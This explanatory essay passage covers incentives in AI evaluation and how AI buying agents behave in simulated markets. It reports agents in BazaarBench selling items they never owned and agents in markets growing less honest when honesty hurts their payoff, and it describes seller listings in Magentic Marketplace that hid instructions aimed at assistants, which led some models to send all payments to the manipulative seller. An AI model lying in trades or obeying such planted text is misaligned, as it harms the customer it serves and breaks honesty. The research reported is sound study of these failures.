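Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out any task. They then consider an evaluator who tests a single task picked at random from those she knows. The loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

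4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference there can be between two models on any task, and D measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from what matters. The method works because the developer doesn't know the limits of what the evaluator can test. If he found out which two skills she could test, he would go back to training only those. Tasks that neither of them has thought of get no deliberate effort in either case.

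Repeated testing gradually reveals what the evaluator can test. Suppose there are N tasks and she reveals k of them in each round. If the developer starts with accurate expectations about what matters, the limit on the loss after t rounds is

4 × B × kt ÷ (kt + N)

The loss can never exceed B, so this guarantee is useful only while kt is less than a third of N. With 1,000 tasks and ten revealed each week, the guarantee runs out after 33 weeks. If she reveals one task a week, it lasts 333 weeks, but the variance of the weekly score is about ten times as large. Truong and colleagues find that she can restore the right incentives in the long run by continually adding tasks she did not know about before.

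Their argument applies even if the developer never sees the test questions. In practice, questions do leak into training data, and tests have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. A developer who trains a model to score well on such a test may partly be training it to fit the test's faults.

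### AI agents that buy

AI systems also receive evidence from people who want to influence them. According to figures cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23 per cent made a purchase with its help in December 2025. When an AI agent chooses for a customer, it relies largely on descriptions that sellers write.

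*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants represented customers who wanted particular dishes or building work, and other AI agents represented the businesses. A customer's gain was the value of having the request met in full, minus the price paid. In one set of experiments, some businesses used false or manipulative descriptions, ranging from invented credentials to text disguised as instructions to the assistant.

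The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest false instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when given false instructions.

The box seller manipulated a buyer who still chose by her own rule, whereas an assistant that obeys a false instruction hidden in a description no longer chooses by its customer's rule. An expected-value maximiser would instead treat the instruction as evidence about the business that wrote it, and probably as evidence against that business.

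Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much ordinary sales language is worth to a seller. They showed models two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, but added one sentence to one description, such as a claim that the product was popular or that experts recommended it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In total, they ran 113,472 trials on seven models, many of them old by late 2026.

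In six of the conditions tested, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to cancel this advantage ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. The choice rate doesn't reflect this difference because even a tiny advantage can decide between two otherwise identical products. An ideal maximiser would choose the favoured product every time, whether it valued the added sentence at one cent or $20.

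A popularity claim may deserve some weight if sellers can't easily lie about it. If any seller can add the claim to any product, it should carry no weight. So Buecheler and colleagues don't treat every price premium as a mistake. They also cite earlier work on AI search assistants, which found that manipulative web pages could promote one seller's products, but that recommendation rates for all products fell as more sellers used the tactic.

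Sellers are likely to adapt to whatever buying agents respond to. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, who built a simulated shop to test such agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), expect sellers to use their own AI agents to adjust product listings. When AI agents trade with each other, they can supply misleading evidence as well as receive it. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which five models traded for users over 45 runs, and compares the agents' claims with records of what they owned. The failures included sales of items the seller never had.

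*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier studies, that AI agents in markets repeatedly become less honest once honesty conflicts with their payoff. It proposes that marketplace operators change those payoffs with reputation penalties, instead of relying on developers to make each model honest.

### How closely buying agents resemble expected-value maximisers

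Bansal and colleagues told their assistants to maximise the customer's gain. When given the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain.

The models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Extra options can't harm an ideal maximiser on average if considering them takes no resources, because it can ignore them.

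The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market. Third offers usually had almost no chance. Bansal and colleagues think the assistants were satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. They suspect that this partly explains the harm from longer lists, since an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first. A seller can win over such a buyer without manipulating its estimates, by making an acceptable offer before anyone else replies.

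Wording that adds no information can also change which product a model chooses. Buecheler and colleagues compared a product described as one that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" with one that 1 in 10 buyers return. The two descriptions are equivalent, so an expected-value maximiser would pay nothing extra for the first. The models accepted a higher price for it, and the premium was one of the largest in the study. They also favoured whichever product came first on the page. If each product came first equally often, a model that always picked the first one would choose each half the time and so seem to have no preference between them.

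Good's theorem does little to protect these agents, because it assumes a buyer who maximises expected value and updates correctly. Satisficing limits the power of enormous promises, because sellers have no reason to promise more than an acceptable amount to an agent that takes the first acceptable offer. Models that compare offers more carefully would remove the advantage of replying first, but would give sellers more reason to outbid each other with promises the agent can't check.
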